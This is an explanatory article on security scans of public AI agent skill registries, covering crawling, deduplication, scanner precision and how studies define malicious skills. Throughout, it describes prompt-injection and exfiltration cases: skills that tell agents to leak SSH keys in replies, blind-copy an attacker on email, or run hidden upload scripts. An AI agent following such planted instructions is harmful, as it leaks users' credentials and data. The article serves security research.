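# Large-scale security scans of public agent skill collections

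## What an agent skill is and what a security scan of skills measures

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and data files, that an AI agent loads when it needs to do a particular kind of task. An agent here is a language model that can act on a computer by opening files, running commands and sending requests over the internet. People share skills on public sites, much as programmers share software packages. Since late 2025, researchers and security companies have downloaded skills from these sites in bulk, checked them with automated tools, and reported what share is dangerous.

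The share of skills reported as malicious, suspicious or vulnerable ranges from 0.16% to 46.8% across studies. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, which is 0.16%. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives 46.8% as the share of skills on one site, ClawHub, that the site's own scanners reported as suspicious. Some of that gap could be real, since different people publish on different sites, but most of it comes from what each study counted and how. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drew on the same two sites as the 0.16% study, one month earlier and with several of the same researchers, and found that 26.1% of skills had at least one "vulnerability", broadly defined. The 0.16% includes only skills that two reviewers judged to be deliberate abuse after running them.

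### Inside a skill

Suppose somebody writes a skill for converting currencies. The example is invented, but it follows the real format:

```
currency-convert/
├── SKILL.md
└── scripts/
    └── rates.py
```

And this is the whole of SKILL.md:

```
---
name: currency-convert
description: Converts amounts between currencies at today's
  rate. Use when the user wants a price in another currency.
---
1. Find the amount and the two currencies in the request.
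2. Run scripts/rates.py with the two currency codes.
3. Multiply, round to two decimals, and state the rate used.
```

The lines between the dashes are metadata. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the published definition of the format, requires a name and a description there and makes the other fields optional. The instructions below the metadata are in ordinary prose, with no restriction on their form. The script is optional too, and 88.5% of the skills that Liu, Wang and colleagues analysed had only instructions. Holzbauer and colleagues found scripts in 44.1% of ClawHub's skills, compared with 11.8% to 15.7% in their other sources.

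An agent reads a skill in stages. When it starts up, it loads only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens apiece (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the user then asks what 40 pounds comes to in euros, the request matches the description and the agent reads the rest of SKILL.md. When it reaches step 2, it runs `rates.py` without reading it. According to *Agent Skills*, Anthropic's documentation for the feature, only the script's output enters the model's context (the text the model is working from). This saves tokens, but it also means the model normally won't see a malicious line of code that it might have refused to run.

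The script normally runs with the permissions of the person using the agent, so it can open any file that person can open. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it also has the same network access as any other program on the machine. Skills that developers run through Anthropic's programming interface are an exception, because they run in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with no network access. But Liu, Chen and colleagues treat full user privileges, with little checking at installation, as the typical case.

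The format gives a skill no way to declare limits on what it will do. The specification has no `permissions` field, although a sample SKILL.md in *Agent Skills in the Wild* includes one. The closest field is the experimental `allowed-tools`, which lists pre-approved tools and so can only loosen the checks. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Agent Skills*, called the specification "deliciously tiny" and also "quite heavily under-specified". Apart from one free-text description, the metadata therefore gives a person scanning skills little to compare a skill's behaviour with.

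A skill's instructions can do harm without any script. An agent treats SKILL.md as guidance, so a sentence there telling it to send a copy of the conversation to an outside address may work as well as code would. This would be both prompt injection (text that makes an agent follow instructions its user did not give or want) and data exfiltration (sending keys, files or conversations to a party the user has not approved).

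Anthropic introduced the format on October 16, 2025, for Claude Code and its other Claude products, and published it as an open standard on December 18, according to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). (*Agent Skills in the Wild* dates the open standard to October, when the format first launched.) Agent Skills' *Client Showcase* lists a few dozen compatible products, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and VS Code. A single skill, including a malicious one, can therefore reach the users of many different agents.

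### Sites that host skills and sites that index them

A registry is a public site where people find skills. Some registries host the files themselves, and others only link to files hosted elsewhere.

OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers, and its registry, ClawHub, stores the skill files. According to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, a publisher uploads the skill folder, and each release becomes a separate version record that nobody can alter afterwards. A researcher who scans version 1.2 of a ClawHub skill can therefore tell other researchers exactly which files the scan covered.

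The registry skills.sh, run by the web company Vercel, is an index. According to Vercel's *About skills.sh*, it lists every public skill that people install with an open command-line tool. Vercel's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the skills stay in their authors' repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub, where the authors maintain them. Both of the Liu studies drew on two other indexes, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. In December 2025, the front page of skillsmp.com, SkillsMP's *Agent Skills Marketplace*, described a program that regularly collected skills from public GitHub repositories with at least two stars (a star is roughly a user's bookmark).

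A scan of an index covers whatever each link led to on the day of the download. The author can later change the skill without uploading anything to the index, or delete it and leave a dead link. The same GitHub repository can also appear in several indexes, so a study that adds up their listings may count a skill more than once.

None of these sites offers an unfiltered sample of the skills people write, either. ClawHub lets anyone publish but runs automated checks on releases, and its moderators can hide or block them. Vercel's partner companies audit the skills on skills.sh, and the site drops any skill that fails all of their audits. The two-star rule at skillsmp.com filters for popularity rather than security. A low rate of malicious skills in a registry may therefore partly reflect what the registry had removed before researchers scanned it.

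### Pattern, weakness and intent

Go back to the currency skill. Its script has to identify itself to an exchange-rate service, and for that it needs an API key, which is in effect a password for a program. The two lines that matter are these:

```
key = os.environ["RATES_API_KEY"]
reply = requests.get(RATE_SERVICE, headers={"Authorization": key})
```

The first line reads the key from an environment variable, a named value that the operating system makes available to a running program. The second line sends the key to the service with the request. Whether this skill is dangerous depends on which of three meanings of "dangerous" we use.

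The skill does contain a risky pattern. Liu, Wang and colleagues print a sample rule that matches exactly this way of reading an environment variable, and a scanner using that rule alone would flag the skill. But reading a key this way is also normal, and any legitimate skill that uses a paid service is likely to contain a line similar to the first one here. OpenClaw's user documentation, *Skills*, explains how authors declare the variable a skill needs. The user enters the key in the settings, and OpenClaw places it in the environment for the length of the run.

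Whether somebody can exploit the script depends on things the rule does not check. Suppose the author, wanting helpful error messages, has the script print the whole request whenever the service is down. The key is then in the script's output, which goes into the model's context. A web page that the agent opens later in the same session could contain a prompt injection instructing it to post everything it has seen to some address. An attacker could then get the user's key, even though the author meant no harm. If the script prints only the exchange rate, the key can't leak this way, though the line that reads the key is the same in both versions.

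*Did the author mean harm?* If `RATE_SERVICE` pointed to a server belonging to the skill's author, who has no exchange-rate service and wants the keys, both lines would be exactly the same. Liu, Chen and colleagues give reading environment variables as an example of this problem. It may be ordinary configuration or covert exfiltration, and static analysis, which inspects files without running them, cannot reliably distinguish the two. They therefore counted a skill as malicious only if it showed one of a list of harmful behaviours, such as credential theft, and the implementation pointed to intentional abuse rather than a bug.

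Liu, Wang and colleagues, by contrast, use "vulnerability" to cover code written to do harm, code that is merely careless, and patterns that could enable harm even if nobody intended it. They state that their detection cannot reliably separate these. The measure is defensible, because a company deciding which skills its staff may install might well want to keep out careless ones as well as malicious ones. But it can't be used to estimate how many skill authors are malicious. Holzbauer and colleagues are even more cautious and treat scanner results as alerts that need interpretation. On that reading, until somebody checks a flagged skill, all we know is that a scanner reported it.

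The number of skills with risky patterns is not an upper limit on the number that are exploitable or malicious, because a scanner checks only for patterns its makers thought of. *Agent Skills in the Wild* describes a skill that instructs the agent to summarise the user's SSH keys (the credentials for logging in to other machines) and include them in its reply. The keys leak through the conversation without any suspicious code, so a scan that looks only for code patterns can miss this skill even if it flags thousands of harmless ones.

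### Scoring a scanner on 100 invented skills

Once a study has settled which question it is asking, it can ask how good its scanner is at answering it. The usual measures all come out of one small table. Take 100 invented skills, of which 10 are truly malicious, and a scanner that flags 20:

| | Malicious | Not malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| **Not flagged** | 2 | 78 | 80 |
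| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

- Precision is the share of flagged skills that truly have the property: 8 of 20, or 40%.
- Recall, also known as sensitivity, is the share of skills with the property that the scanner flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of skills *without* the property that the scanner leaves alone: 78 of 90, or about 87%.
- Prevalence is the share of the whole collection that truly has the property: 10 of 100, or 10%.

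The scanner flagged 20% of the collection, but only 10% of the skills were malicious. Reporting that "20% of skills are malicious" based on this scan would therefore double the true figure, even though the scanner catches most malicious skills.

Precision is much lower when malicious skills are rare. If the same scanner, with the same recall and specificity, checks 10,000 skills of which only 10 are malicious, it still catches 8 of them, but it also flags 1,332 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Precision drops from 40% to 0.6%. Because precision depends on the collection as well as the tool, a figure from a test set with many malicious skills does not apply to a registry with few.

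Liu, Wang and colleagues had two security researchers label 200 skills by hand as vulnerable or benign. In the final labels, 63 skills were vulnerable and 137 were benign. The scanner found 52 of the vulnerable skills, a recall of 82.5%, and wrongly flagged 8 benign ones, for a precision of 86.7% (52 of 60). The paper's error counts also imply a specificity of about 94% (129 of 137). These are good results for detecting skills that are "vulnerable" in the broad sense above, but they don't measure how well the scanner detects malice, because the labels did not separate malice from carelessness.

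All of this takes the labels as the truth, and the labels are the opinions of people. Studies check them by having two reviewers work independently and then computing Cohen's kappa, which measures how far the reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of skills on which the two agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned their own number of "malicious" labels at random. Suppose the rows of the table above are one reviewer's verdicts and the columns are another's. They agree on 8 + 78 = 86 of the 100 skills. One reviewer says "malicious" 20% of the time and the other 10%, so they would agree on 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 74% of skills by chance. Kappa is (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. When most skills are harmless, two reviewers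 can agree most of the time just by saying "harmless" often.

The same arithmetic can be used to check published figures. Liu, Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.83 for whether each of 200 hand-labelled skills was vulnerable or benign. They also report that the reviewers disagreed on 34 skills, or 17%. If all 34 disagreements were about whether a skill was vulnerable, kappa would be about 0.6. Both figures can be right only if more than half of the disagreements were about which kind of vulnerability a skill had. But the paper describes most of them as cases where code could be either legitimate functionality or a possible attack, which suggests the reviewers disagreed about whether the skill was vulnerable at all. Even a kappa of 0.83 would show only that the reviewers applied the definition in the same way. Two reviewers who both counted every read of an environment variable as an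 attack would agree perfectly, even if many of those reads were harmless.

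## Collecting the skills

Prevalence is a share of a collection of skills, so researchers have to build the collection before they can estimate it. They use a crawler, a program that works through a site and saves what it finds. They choose the registries, list the entries, download the files, remove duplicates and filter out whatever they can't analyse. Every step leaves out some skills, and the omissions aren't always random.

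The rates quoted so far come from three academic collections. Liu, Wang and colleagues built the first in December 2025, and Liu, Chen and colleagues built the second a month later. *Malicious Or Not* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), the first version of *Context Matters*, describes the third.

| | December 2025 | January 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Study** | Liu, Wang and colleagues | Liu, Chen and colleagues | Holzbauer and colleagues |
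| **Sources** | skills.rest, skillsmp.com | skills.rest, skillsmp.com | ClawHub, skills.sh, SkillsDirectory, GitHub |
| **Entries found** | 42,447 | 98,380 | 349,664, with overlaps |
| **Final collection** | 31,132 | 98,380 | 238,180 |
| **Matching of duplicates** | Repository address and content hash | No step described | Hash of the whole skill |
| **Other exclusions** | Under 10 lines of instructions; not in English | None described | Slow or very large downloads |

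The three totals count slightly different things. The January figure adds 25,187 entries from skills.rest to 73,193 from skillsmp.com. Both sites index GitHub, so their listings overlap and the number of distinct skills must be lower by an unknown amount. For the March figure, Holzbauer and colleagues downloaded 55,366 skills listed on skills.sh and another 77,456 that they found in the same repositories, so more than half of the skills they counted under skills.sh were not listed there.

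The scans also drew on different registries. Neither Liu study included ClawHub, so both missed skills that exist only there. The security company Snyk audited skills from ClawHub and skills.sh.

### Listing the entries

The simplest way to list a registry's skills is to request them page by page. In December, skills.rest returned 60 skills per request, so about 457 requests covered its 27,365 entries. If people publish or delete skills during the crawl, entries can shift between pages, and the crawler may miss some or save them twice. The ClawHub crawler in *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) instead used cursors, which are markers in each reply that show where the next page starts. Both methods collect only the skills that the registry lists.

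For skillsmp.com, both Liu studies used the site's search function. The crawler searched for each letter of the alphabet (and in December, each of the ten digits) and merged the results. This method could miss skills whose names start with a Chinese character. If the site limits how many results a search returns, it could also miss skills that fall below the cut-off. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a later study of the same two sites, combined prefix searches with browsing by category. On skills.rest it also crawled in random order, because a crawler that goes by popularity or alphabetical order and stops early gets a skewed sample.

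It is hard to tell how complete the early searches were. Between the two Liu crawls, the number of entries rose from 15,082 to 73,193 on skillsmp.com and fell from 27,365 to 25,187 on skills.rest. Both studies describe much the same method, so growth is the most likely reason for the jump on skillsmp.com, but it could also have occurred if the December search hit a limit.

GitHub itself is harder to list because its code search, which can find files named SKILL.md, returns at most 1,000 results per query. Holzbauer and colleagues avoided this limit by using GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub. They took daily snapshots from October 2025, when Anthropic introduced skills, and looked for likely keywords in repository titles and activity data. This gave them 546,512 repositories to download and search, which yielded 25,014 candidates with a SKILL.md file. The method misses any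 repository without those keywords in its title or activity data, such as an ordinary web application with one skill in a subfolder.

Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026) made code search work in *GitSkills* by splitting the search by file size until every range was small enough to retrieve in full. In July 2026 they collected 3,797,117 SKILL.md files this way, although GitHub estimated the total at about 349,000. Their collection has nearly eight times as many distinct files as the March collection has skills, partly because people had published many more skills by July.

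Even 3.8 million is a lower bound, because GitHub's search covers only the default branch of each repository and leaves out inactive repositories and files of 384 KB or more. It also leaves out forks (copies of a repository under another account) unless they have more stars than the original. A fork that adds malicious code to a popular skill would therefore usually not appear in the results.

### Skills that disappear before the download

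Index entries are only links, and the repositories they point to have often been deleted. In the December crawl, 7,353 of the 42,447 entries (17.3%) led to deleted repositories. Liu, Wang and colleagues removed these, along with 3,962 skills that were duplicates, very short or not in English.

They warn that the deleted skills may have been malicious more often than those that remain, since platforms and users remove malicious skills they detect. For example, after Liu, Chen and colleagues reported the 157 malicious skills confirmed in the January study, the registries removed or de-indexed all of them. Anyone who repeated the crawl afterwards would find none of the 157 and might conclude that attackers had never used these sites.

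Most of the missing skills were probably deleted for harmless reasons, such as people abandoning projects or making them private. But malicious skills are rare, so even a few among the missing would substantially change the malicious rate. If 1 in 100 of the 7,353 missing skills had been malicious, that would be about 74 skills, nearly half the number confirmed in January from a crawl more than twice the size. The missing skills have much less effect on the broad vulnerability rate of 26.1%. Even if 40% of them had been vulnerable, including them would raise the rate only to about 28.8%.

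The March crawl ran into several kinds of loss:

- 21,800 entries pointed to a folder that was no longer in its repository.
- 3,991 repositories behind skills.sh entries no longer existed.
- 188 repositories had become private or required a login.
- The crawl left out one large subdirectory of SkillsDirectory, with 13,304 skills, or 40% of that site's entries.

The 21,800 dead references look alarming but are probably the less serious problem. Holzbauer and colleagues attribute them to authors reorganising their repositories. Since the crawl also picked up unlisted skills from the repositories behind skills.sh, it may have caught some of the moved skills at their new location. The vanished repositories are more like the December deletions, and nobody can inspect what was in them. (In some cases a stranger can also register the abandoned address and put a new skill there.)

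Deletions have stayed common. In June 2026, *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) collected software engineering skills from four marketplaces and dropped 2,067 of 13,564, or 15%, because their repositories were gone.

A crawler can also miss part of a skill. The crawler in *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* skipped oversized and non-text files and kept only a record of what it had skipped. If an attacker puts harmful code in a compiled program, a scanner that relies on such a crawler can't examine it.

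### Copies and near-copies

People reuse skills by copying folders, so collections contain many duplicates. To find them, most studies compute a hash of each file, which is a short string derived from the file's contents. With SHA-256, the usual method, identical files always give the same string and changing a single character gives a completely different one, so a program can compare strings instead of whole files. Destefanis and colleagues found that 50.5% of their 3.8 million files were exact copies of another file in the collection.

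Comparing hashes finds only exact copies. If somebody copies the currency skill from earlier and changes "two decimals" to "2 decimals", the copy counts as a new skill. *SkillCenter* (2026) gives a real case, a copy of Anthropic's theme-factory skill with one extra line containing an identification number. The copy has a new hash, although the two files are about 98% similar by a standard measure of text overlap.

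In *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how many duplicates exact hashing misses. Among 137,470 skills, exact hashing identified 20,016 redundant entries. Their own detector, which compares metadata, prose and code separately, identified 81,427, or 59% of the collection. The second count is less certain because it depends on how similar two skills must be before the detector treats them as copies, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases.

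The choice of files to hash also matters. Holzbauer and colleagues hashed the complete skill, while *OpenSkillRisk* hashed only a normalised version of SKILL.md. If an attacker copies the currency skill and changes only `rates.py`, so that it sends the user's key somewhere else, the original and the copy will have different whole-folder hashes but the same SKILL.md hash. A study that hashes only SKILL.md will then keep just one of them, which may well be the harmless one.

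Removing too many near-duplicates can be worse for a security scan than removing too few. One of the malicious skills in the January study was a 98.3% match for a legitimate PowerPoint skill. The attacker had added three lines telling the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to an outside server. A crawl that merged near-copies might have discarded this skill. However, 85 of the 157 confirmed malicious skills came from a single template with different brand names filled in, and exact hashing would count them as 85 separate skills. Scanning all 85 doesn't require giving each one full weight in a prevalence rate.

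### Short skills and other languages

Liu, Wang and colleagues excluded skills with fewer than 10 lines of instructions because they considered these typically placeholders. This cutoff would have excluded the currency skill, which has three lines of instructions, along with its script. When they varied the cutoff between 5 and 20 lines, the share of vulnerable skills stayed between 24.9% and 27.3%, which suggests that the overall rate depends little on the cutoff. The effect on malicious skills is less clear, because they are so rare that leaving them out would barely change that share. An attacker needs only one line to tell an agent to download and run a program, so a short skill can still be malicious.

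They also removed non-English skills to keep the language-model analysis consistent. They don't report how many they removed, but *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) applied an English-only filter to 133,149 skills from skills.sh and lost 9,830 (7.4%). The loss is modest but falls entirely on particular groups of users, so the December study could not have detected any attacks that targeted Chinese or Russian speakers with skills in their own languages.

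### How many skills contain scripts

The December crawl started with 54,980 scripts and ended with 3,574, a fall of 93.5%, although the number of skills fell by only 27%. Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute 34,956 of the 51,406 removals to keeping only one copy of each script that appeared in multiple skills. Another 12,337 were boilerplate, such as standard installation templates, and 4,113 were unrelated files from the same repositories.

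But the paper also gives 3,574 as the number of *skills* that contain scripts, 11.5% of the total, and the two uses are inconsistent. It counts 1,732 for Python, 1,242 for shell and 979 for JavaScript or TypeScript. These add up to 3,953, which is more than 3,574 because, according to the paper, one skill may use several languages. So the 3,574 must be skills, which together contain at least 3,953 scripts.

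A bigger problem is that it's unclear how skills with shared scripts were classified. If 50 skills contain the same helper script and the researchers kept one copy, the other 49 may have been counted as having no scripts. The main text refers readers to an appendix for a sensitivity analysis, but the appendix tests only the 10-line threshold. The classification affects one of the study's main findings, that 40.6% of skills with scripts were vulnerable compared with 24.2% of those without. If the 49 were counted as having no scripts, the second group includes skills that do have them.

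The March crawl provides an indirect check on the December figure of 11.5%, which is just below the 11.8% to 15.7% that Holzbauer and colleagues found outside ClawHub. If the December study had miscounted a large share of its skills, its figure would probably be much lower. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the sites and months differ.

ClawHub is the outlier at 44.1%. Holzbauer and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that ClawHub caters specifically to OpenClaw, while the other sources serve agents in general. ClawHub skills also contain more internet addresses, with 54.3% including at least one that resolves to North America, compared with 34% on SkillsDirectory and GitHub. Among ClawHub skills with scripts, 13.2% lack the `scripts/` folder that the specification designates for them, compared with about 3% elsewhere. A scanner that checks only that folder would miss their code.

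A flag rate from ClawHub therefore can't be used to estimate the rate on skills.sh, even with the same scanner, because many scanner rules match code and addresses. Pooling the sources doesn't solve this, because ClawHub supplied only 7% of the March collection and an average over all 238,180 skills mostly reflects skills from GitHub.

### Skills that no public crawl reaches

Liu, Chen and colleagues say their crawl excludes private repositories, repositories that neither site indexes, skills that people share directly or deploy inside companies, and official collections curated by the platforms. A GitHub search can find many of the unindexed repositories, and a separate crawl could cover the official collections.

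Even a good crawler can't collect private or directly shared skills. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), which gathered 138,133 distinct skills from public sources, calls a small bias of this kind unavoidable. The direction of the bias is unknown. A company's internal skills may be safer than public ones because colleagues write them, or more careless because no outsider reads them. A public crawl also can't count attacks in which someone sends a malicious skill directly to a chosen victim, since the attacker never has to publish it.

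## Deciding what counts as a finding

Before researchers scan a collection, they have to decide what the scanner should report. Their criteria differ so much that the same skill could count as probably malicious in one study, a medium risk in another, and clean in a third.

Liu, Wang and colleagues look for 14 patterns in four categories. They took the categories from established lists of security risks and worked out the patterns by reading 500 skills. Snyk (2026) uses eight threat categories at three risk levels. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a fuller account of the same research by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, lists a ninth category for skills that modify system services. Liu, Chen and colleagues define a malicious skill by six abusive behaviours.

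| | Liu, Wang and colleagues | Snyk | Liu, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt injection** | Instruction override (H), hidden instructions (H), exfiltration commands (H), behaviour manipulation (M) | Prompt injection (C), third-party content exposure (M) | Agent manipulation |
| **Data exfiltration** | External transmission (M), environment variable harvesting (H), file system enumeration (M), context leakage (H) | Improper credential handling (H), hardcoded secrets (H) | Data exfiltration, credential theft |
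| **Permissions** | Excessive permissions (L), running as administrator (M), credential access (H) | Direct money access (M), modifying system services (M) | Privilege abuse |
| **Scripts and dependencies** | Unpinned dependencies (L), external script fetching (H), obfuscated code (H) | Malicious code (C), suspicious downloads (C), unverifiable dependencies (M) | Remote execution |
| **Any of these** | | | Hidden functionality |

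The letters stand for critical, high, medium and low severity. The rows follow the categories of Liu, Wang and colleagues, and the other two schemes fit them only roughly. For instance, Snyk's "malicious code" includes scripts that exfiltrate data.

Liu, Chen and colleagues also use 14 patterns, first to pick out candidates for a closer check and later to label the individual vulnerabilities in the skills they confirm as malicious. They reuse the codes from the earlier study but change some of the meanings, so comparing the two papers code by code would give some nonsensical results. SC1 changed from an unpinned dependency to command injection, and E4 changed from leaking the conversation to scanning the network. E1, sending data to an outside address, kept its meaning but went from medium to high severity.

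### The same pattern in harmful and harmless skills

Liu, Wang and colleagues use "data exfiltration" to cover sending data to a fixed outside address without consent, collecting secrets from environment variables, searching for sensitive files and passing on the conversation. One of their cases is a cloud backup skill with 2,847 downloads. Its script gathered API keys, SSH configuration and git credentials and sent them to a server that posed as a backup service.

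A monitoring skill that sends an alert when something breaks also transmits data. The real code that Liu, Wang and colleagues print as an example of external transmission posts an alert, along with the machine's name, to an address it reads from a configuration setting. If the user chose that address, the skill is doing what the user installed it for.

Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, show how little this kind of finding can say about a skill. They compared scanner findings for 67,453 ClawHub skills with the registry's own verdicts of clean, suspicious or malicious. SkillSpector, a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA, reported data exfiltration in 1,196 clean skills and 996 suspicious ones. Since ClawHub has more clean skills than suspicious ones, the rates are 2.9% and 3.9%, which is still a small difference. An email summariser that delivers to a channel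 the user has set up, for example, sends private data out quite properly. (The verdicts came from a language model, so this compares two automated opinions.)

**Prompt injection** is hard to define for skills, because a skill consists of instructions meant to change what the agent does. Snyk therefore defines it as hidden or deceptive instructions outside the skill's stated purpose. Liu, Chen and colleagues found an email skill that fits this definition because it told the agent to blind-copy an attacker on messages with several recipients, without asking or telling the user.

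Rules that match words can flag harmless instructions. One of the simplified rules that Liu, Chen and colleagues print matches "always", "never" or "must" followed by a word such as "run" or "execute", so it flags "Always run the tests before committing". Another matches any HTML comment, including a reminder from one editor to the next. In that study, a match was only a reason to check the skill more closely.

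Liu, Wang and colleagues define excessive permissions as access beyond what a skill's stated function requires. Their invented example is a skill for fixing code style that requests permission to read and write every file on the disk and to contact any server. A backup skill might need the same access to files, and there are good reasons for a system administration skill to run commands as administrator.

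A skill's optional list of pre-approved tools is little help in judging what access the skill needs. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,309 skills from ClawHub and skillsmp.com. Of the 6,061 with readable metadata, only 770 listed any pre-approved tools, and 457 of those lists left out something the skill could do. An incomplete list is weak evidence of deception, because the list doesn't restrict anything and skill authors have little reason to keep it accurate.

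The boundary between privilege escalation and data exfiltration is also partly arbitrary. Liu, Wang and colleagues count a skill that reads an Amazon cloud key from an environment variable as data exfiltration, but one that reads the same key from a file as privilege escalation. An attacker would gain the same access either way, so the reported rates for the separate categories depend on a choice that the researchers acknowledge is a judgement call.

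**Unsafe scripts.** All three schemes cover skills that download code and run it. In a harmful example from Snyk, the setup instructions tell the agent to fetch a password-protected archive, unpack it and run the program inside. The password is there to keep antivirus software from inspecting the contents.

Plenty of respectable software installs itself by downloading a script and running it immediately. Liu, Wang and colleagues illustrate external script fetching with a real skill that installs act, a tool for running GitHub workflows, this way. The same example includes an installer from Google's cloud domain. The practice is still risky because whoever controls the remote script can change it after the user has reviewed the skill. Liu, Wang and colleagues rate it high severity, while Snyk rates it medium and reserves its critical level for downloads from sources that look untrustworthy,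 such as unknown domains. Snyk's distinction seems the better one to measure, though someone has to decide which sources to trust.

### Reading intent from severity

Liu, Wang and colleagues treat high severity as a sign of likely malice by the skill's author, medium as ambiguous, and low as a sign of likely negligence. Each pattern has a fixed severity tier, and a skill with several patterns gets the highest tier among them.

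Suppose the currency skill's author forgot to specify a version of the library that the script uses to contact the exchange-rate service. This unpinned dependency is low severity. The script also reads `RATES_API_KEY` from the environment, which matches the sample rule for environment variable harvesting, a high-severity pattern. A language model reviews matches and may clear the skill, but if it confirms the pattern, the skill automatically goes into the top tier, without a separate check of whether the author meant harm.

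Researchers can apply this method to 31,132 skills without debating each author's motives, and others can check the mapping because it is written down. Human judgement isn't an easy substitute, since the study's own reviewers often disagreed. The inference is also fairly plausible for some patterns. For example, hiding instructions in invisible characters usually takes an author some effort.

The inference is much weaker for environment variables. In a sample of 1,218 skills that Liu, Wang and colleagues sorted by purpose, the eight high-severity patterns had 401 matches. Environment variable harvesting had the most, with 127. So the most common evidence of "likely malice" is a pattern that ordinary skills can match just by using a paid service. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk advise developers to handle credentials "through environment files or vaults", and a developer who follows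 that advice can end up in the top tier of Liu, Wang and colleagues' scheme.

*Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a library of 163 research skills that its authors maintain and check with a third-party scanner. Of the scanner's 34 critical findings, 28 came from rules that fire when a skill reads an environment variable and makes a network call. The maintainers call this a systematic false positive, because the skills were using their own API keys with the matching services. They are defending their own library, but such services do normally work this way.

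Liu, Wang and colleagues themselves provide the best test of the mapping. They manually reviewed the 87 highest-risk skills, which had a high-severity pattern, a confident verdict from the language model and findings in at least two categories. Of these, 23 (26.4%) showed clear signs of malicious intent, and the rest could have been either malicious or careless. "Clear signs" is a demanding standard, so the true malicious share may be higher. Still, if only about a quarter of the most suspicious skills meet it, "likely malicious" is too strong a label for the whole top tier, which contains 5.2% of all skills. Applying the 26.4% rate to that tier gives about 1.4% of all skills, which is probably still too high because the 87 were the worst cases.

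The mapping can also classify an attack as negligence. An attacker could publish a harmless package, have a skill depend on it without specifying a version, and add malicious code to the package later. The unpinned dependency would count as low severity, and so as likely negligence. It would also be hard to tell apart from the innocent cases, since Pandey and colleagues found at least one unpinned dependency in 2,830 of the 2,871 skills that declared any dependencies.

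### Requiring evidence of deliberate abuse

Liu, Chen and colleagues count a skill as a finding only if it shows at least one of the six behaviours in the table and signs of intentional abuse. The second condition is essential because some of the behaviours are broad. The researchers describe remote execution, for example, as downloading and executing code from external sources, which would include the skill that installs `act`.

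Under this definition, reading a key from the environment can make the currency skill a candidate, but the skill would count as malicious only if two reviewers concluded that it was abusing the key. They would have evidence from running the skill, such as a record of it sending a planted fake key to an undocumented server. The reviewers also compared each skill's behavior with its documentation and found undocumented capabilities in 115 of the 157 confirmed malicious skills.

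Concealment is useful evidence of malicious intent, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. A careless author may forget to document a feature. Koc and colleagues describe a skill for controlling a Roku, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer, that could also accept commands through Telegram, with poor disclosure and no clear access control. The registry marked it as suspicious, which Koc and colleagues attribute to incomplete disclosure rather than malice. A dishonest author, on the other hand, can disclose data collection in language so bland that few users will understand what they are agreeing to.

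The stricter definition also deliberately excludes skills that are dangerous only through carelessness. Liu, Chen and colleagues don't count a skill that carelessly prints a user's password, however much damage it might do, because it isn't malicious. Their 0.16% therefore can't be used to work out what share of skills would be safe to install. The definition also takes more work to apply, and they applied it only to skills that had already matched a suspicious pattern.

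### Skills that are dangerous by design

Some skills are supposed to do alarming things. A penetration-testing skill, for example, helps a security specialist break into a system with the owner's permission. It may search for passwords, scan files and try to gain administrator access, so its code can closely resemble an attacker's.

Liu, Wang and colleagues identified 89 skills for security work in their sample of 1,218, and their scanner flagged 60 of them (67.4%). A manual review found that 41 of the 60 behaved like legitimate tools, while the other 19 showed signs of a problem, such as hidden exfiltration or a deceptive description. Counting only those 19 lowers the rate to 21.4%.

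The paper describes 21.4% as still above the average for all skills, but the average it reports is 26.1%. It also concludes that security skills are 3.5 times as likely as documentation skills to contain vulnerabilities, based on the unadjusted 67.4% and 19.4%. With the adjusted 21.4% for security skills, the ratio is only 1.1. That comparison isn't fair either, because the researchers did not review the flagged documentation skills for false alarms in the same way. The data don't show whether security skills are any worse than others after accounting for what they are meant to do.

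Leaving out security skills changes the overall result only slightly, from 26.1% to 24.8%. They matter much more when a study counts malicious skills, because there are far fewer of those. Pandey and colleagues rated 5.4% of their skills malicious or suspicious, and openly published attack tools made up about a third of the skills with any sign of a threat. Without these tools, the rate would be about 3.6%. They note that 5.4% is close to the 5.2% from Liu, Wang and colleagues and treat this as weak support for both figures. That support is very weak if a third of one group consists of honestly described tools. Liu, Chen and colleagues, by contrast, cleared penetration-testing utilities and credential managers when they found no abuse.

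Part of the disagreement is about who the victim is. Koc and colleagues discuss a browser automation skill that openly advertises ways around CAPTCHAs and bot detection. ClawHub classified it as malicious, although it may do exactly what the person installing it wants, and the likely victims are the websites it visits. Koc and colleagues compare this to how antivirus companies treat hacking tools and "potentially unwanted applications", which a company may block without claiming that they attack the people who use them. A registry can reasonably refuse to host such a skill, but a reader who sees it in a count of malicious skills will probably assume that it harms the people who install it.

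### Counting carelessness and malice together

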